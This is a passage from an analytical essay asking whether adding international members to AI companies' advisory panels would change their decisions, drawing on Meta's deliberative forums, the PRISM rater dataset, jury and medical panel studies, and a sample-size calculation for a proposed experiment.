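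The criteria predicted the choices of a new, more international group about as well as they predicted the choices of the people who wrote them. This is a weak test, because many of the criteria, such as "Cite evidence", would please almost anyone. More divisive criteria could easily disappear when the researchers cut each list to at most four. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary, but the short list included neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

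### Differences between countries in Meta's forums

Of these exercises, only Meta's forums have detailed published results by country. In October 2023, participants spent a weekend discussing chatbots in small groups by video and questioning experts. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab designed the event. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares participants' opinions before and after the event. The table shows support afterwards.

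| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use people's online activity to personalise chats | 65% | 32% | 59% | 43% |
| Do so with the user's permission | 83% | 58% | 80% | 71% |
| Use past chats without telling the user | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| Use past chats if users know and can delete them | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| Take perspectives from the country where the chatbot was made | 77% | 51% | 48% | 58% |

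Brazilians clearly supported using people's online activity and Germans clearly opposed it, so Meta would have heard opposite answers depending on which of the two countries it asked. Support differed by 33 points between them, far more than the weekend of discussion changed it in any country (less than five points). But once the proposal required the user's permission, a majority in all four countries supported it, so a company looking for a rule that works everywhere could have found this one by consulting any of the four.

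The differences may not be entirely cultural. The German participants were on average 13 years older than the Brazilians, and older people may worry more about privacy. Meta also chose the countries, all of which have many Meta users. Each country held its own discussions, so the results don't show whether a few Brazilians would have changed the minds of a German group, or the reverse.

The 2024 forum, on AI agents that act for their users, had the same limitation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes it as five independent deliberations. Stanford could have placed participants from India, Nigeria and South Africa who were comfortable in English in mixed groups and compared them with single-country groups. The next forum, on AI wearables, was again limited to the United States (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

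Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the company wanted public feedback to complement what it hears from experts. It is unclear which features or rules Meta changed as a result. The forums are good evidence that people in different countries give different advice, but not that Meta followed it.

### Whose ratings decide which model wins

Developers also consult people indirectly, by training models on their ratings. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied how much the choice of raters matters. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models. Participants chose their own topics and rated up to four models' replies to their first message without seeing the numerical scores they were giving.

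The models' ranking changed with where the raters came from. Compared with the overall ranking, one of Meta's Llama models fell seven places among participants from Asia, a model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among those from Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans. These shifts may partly reflect what people talked about, since one model did well in conversations about controversial subjects but poorly when participants could discuss anything. The study also covered only a few countries in most regions, and all participants spoke English.

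Even panels drawn from the same population picked different models. In a simulation, Kirk and colleagues drew random panels from their American participants, let each panel pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model would suit everyone else. Panels of 10 were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that other people liked less. If eight Americans and eight Kenyans gave a company different advice, the difference could therefore be due entirely to which individuals happened to be on each panel.

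The make-up of the larger panels also mattered, though not always in the expected direction. Panels of 100 men made worse choices for the population as a whole than mixed panels of 100. Panels of 100 white Americans made slightly better choices overall but worse ones for Americans who were not white, a loss that the overall average doesn't show. No model could please everyone, and even the most popular one was people's first choice in only 45% of the conversations where it was available.

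### Juries and judges

None of the AI exercises repeated the same discussion with a different group of people, but jury researchers have done this for decades. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Samuel Sommers showed 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all white, and the others had four white and two Black members.

The mixed juries talked for about 51 minutes on average and the all-white ones for about 38. The mixed juries also discussed more of the facts of the case and made about four factual errors each instead of seven. Part of the improvement came from white jurors, who cited more facts and made fewer mistakes when they sat with Black jurors. Even before the discussion, 34% of white jurors on mixed juries privately voted guilty, compared with 51% on all-white juries. With only 29 juries, the experiment was too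 small to show much about final verdicts.

Courts call a new pool of potential jurors for each trial date, and chance largely determines who is in it. The economists Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson used this variation in a 2012 study of verdicts in more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties.

| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
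| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

Trials in the second row often had only one Black person in a pool of about 27, yet the gap between Black and white defendants disappeared in that row. That person was not always chosen for the jury. Lawyers can reject a limited number of potential jurors, and some of the effect may have come from lawyers using their rejections differently when the pool included a Black person.

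Other studies of this kind found effects in only some types of case. Mark Hoekstra and Brittany Street reported in 2021 that Florida juries with more members of the defendant's own gender convicted less often on drug charges, but found no effect for other charges. Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin studied 13 areas of law in American federal appeals courts, where three judges hear each case, and found a consistent effect of judges' gender only in sex discrimination cases. In those cases, male judges were more likely to side with the person alleging discrimination if a woman was on the panel.

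This resembles the result of Google DeepMind's red-teaming experiment, in which raters' group membership mattered for hate speech but not clearly for stereotypes. It also suggests that an adviser's country will matter for only some of an AI company's questions. Someone from Nairobi might change a panel's view of how a chatbot should discuss police violence but not its view of a coding tool. But these studies are about race and gender within one country, and jurors and judges have binding votes that advisers lack.

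Reviews of the literature find weaker effects than the best-known experiments. In 2001 Dennis Devine and colleagues reviewed 45 years of jury research and found that few personal characteristics of jurors reliably predict verdicts. In 2010 Günter Stahl and colleagues combined 108 studies of culturally mixed teams and found that these teams were more creative but had more conflict, and on average performed neither better nor worse than others. A 2024 analysis of 615 reports by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues found that more diverse teams did slightly better on average, but the correlations were all below 0.1, which means that diversity explained less than 1% of the differences in performance. Most of these studies measured how well teams did their work, and a team that performs no better overall can still notice a particular harm that others miss.

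### Medical panels

Panels of doctors are more like AI companies' councils, because their members are experts and often only advise. In 1988 Robert Brook and colleagues asked one panel of American doctors and one of British doctors when it is appropriate to use coronary angiography, in which doctors thread a tube to the heart to examine its arteries. They applied both panels' answers to the records of American patients who had already had the procedure. They found that 17% of the procedures were inappropriate by the American panel's standards and 42% by the British panel's.

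This is one of the most direct comparisons of expert panels from different countries. The two panels presumably had access to much the same medical research, but British doctors worked in a health service that performed the procedure far less often. However, the study compared only one panel from each country. When Paul Shekelle and colleagues later set up three panels with the same mix of specialties to judge the same operations, those panels also disagreed about some patients.

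A doctor's specialty, as well as nationality, can affect what a panel recommends. In 2006, Andrew Hutchings and Rosalind Raine reviewed experiments and other studies of medical consensus panels and found that specialists tended to favour the treatments they provide. An international panel of heart surgeons might therefore recommend more surgery than a panel of mixed specialties from a single city.

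Research on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration shows that a member's vote can change without affecting the committee's decision. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study of nearly 1,400 committee members found that those with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for the drug about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. But when Peter Lurie and colleagues excluded members with conflicts of interest and recounted the votes from earlier meetings, the majority stayed the same every time. A recount measures only part of those members' influence, because it can't show whether they persuaded anyone else.

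### How one new member can change a panel

A new member might change a decision by bringing information that nobody else has. The knowledge argument for wider panels relies on this, but groups are bad at using what only one member knows. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 experiments and found that groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer when the necessary facts were scattered among members than when everyone had all of them. People spend most of a discussion on information they already share. A chair can reduce the problem by asking each adviser for written comments before the meeting.

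Even a newcomer with no special knowledge can make the rest of a group more careful. Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale tested this in 2009 with members of American fraternities and sororities. Three members of the same house discussed a murder mystery, and a fourth person joined them after a few minutes. Groups named the right suspect 29% of the time when the newcomer was from their own house and 60% when the newcomer was from another. The outsiders had no better information. The original members seem to have worked harder to explain their disagreements, although they felt less confident in the result. Similarly, the white jurors in Sommers's study made fewer mistakes in racially mixed groups.

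A change of membership can also shift the majority, but one new member rarely does so alone. On a panel of nine that decides by majority vote, a new member's vote is decisive only if the other eight split four to four. If each of the eight is equally likely to vote either way, that happens 27% of the time. If each has a 70% chance of supporting a launch, it happens 14% of the time, and at 90% it almost never happens. Under a rule that requires unanimity, one member can block a decision, just as one juror who refuses to convict can prevent a verdict.

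Without a binding vote, a single member from Dhaka on an AI company's panel could influence decisions only by providing information or by making the other members more careful. The second effect may fade as the others get to know the newcomer. Phillips and colleagues observed strangers for less than an hour, but a member of a standing council might serve for years.

### How many panels an experiment would need

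Suppose that panels of American experts notice a certain harm in a chatbot's answers half the time, and that adding members from other countries raises this to 60%. That would be a valuable improvement, but a company with one panel of each kind could not detect it, because the two panels would disagree half the time, just as they would by chance if membership made no difference.

A proper experiment needs many panels in each arm, meaning each of the two types being compared. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of panels in each arm that notice the harm, and *p* is the average of the two, the number of panels per arm is

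[1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For 50% and 60%, this is (1.379 + 0.589)² ÷ 0.01, or about 387.

| Share of American panels that notice | Share of international panels that notice | Panels per arm | People needed in panels of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 | About 25,000 |
| 50% | 60% | 387 | About 6,200 |
| 50% | 80% | 39 | About 620 |

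Real councils would take too long to produce this much evidence. Even Meta's Oversight Board, which issued 65 decisions in 2024, would need about 12 years at that rate to decide 774 cases. Researchers could instead set up mock panels of real people, as Sommers did with juries, and run them online in a few weeks.

The experiment could use fewer panels if each one considered several cases. Answers from the same panel tend to resemble each other, so if their correlation is 0.2, 20 answers from one panel provide about as much information as four from different panels (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4.2). The experiment would then need about 93 panels per arm, or roughly 1,500 people. Meta recruited slightly more than that for its 2023 forum.

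The cases should include harmless chatbot answers, because a panel that objected to everything would notice every harm. They should also cover several subjects, since the studies of juries and judges suggest that any effect will appear in only some. A third arm could add Americans from a different profession, to separate the effect of nationality from that of having any outsider present. If a nurse from Ohio improved a panel of Boston psychiatrists as much as a psychiatrist from Lagos did, the company would learn that variety helps but need not come from abroad.

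A second stage could test how the company responds to the advice. Each product manager would read a report from a randomly chosen panel, without being told who was on it, and decide whether to launch, delay or change the product. If international panels noticed more harms but managers made the same decisions whichever report they read, international panels would not make the company's products safer until it changed how it used their advice.
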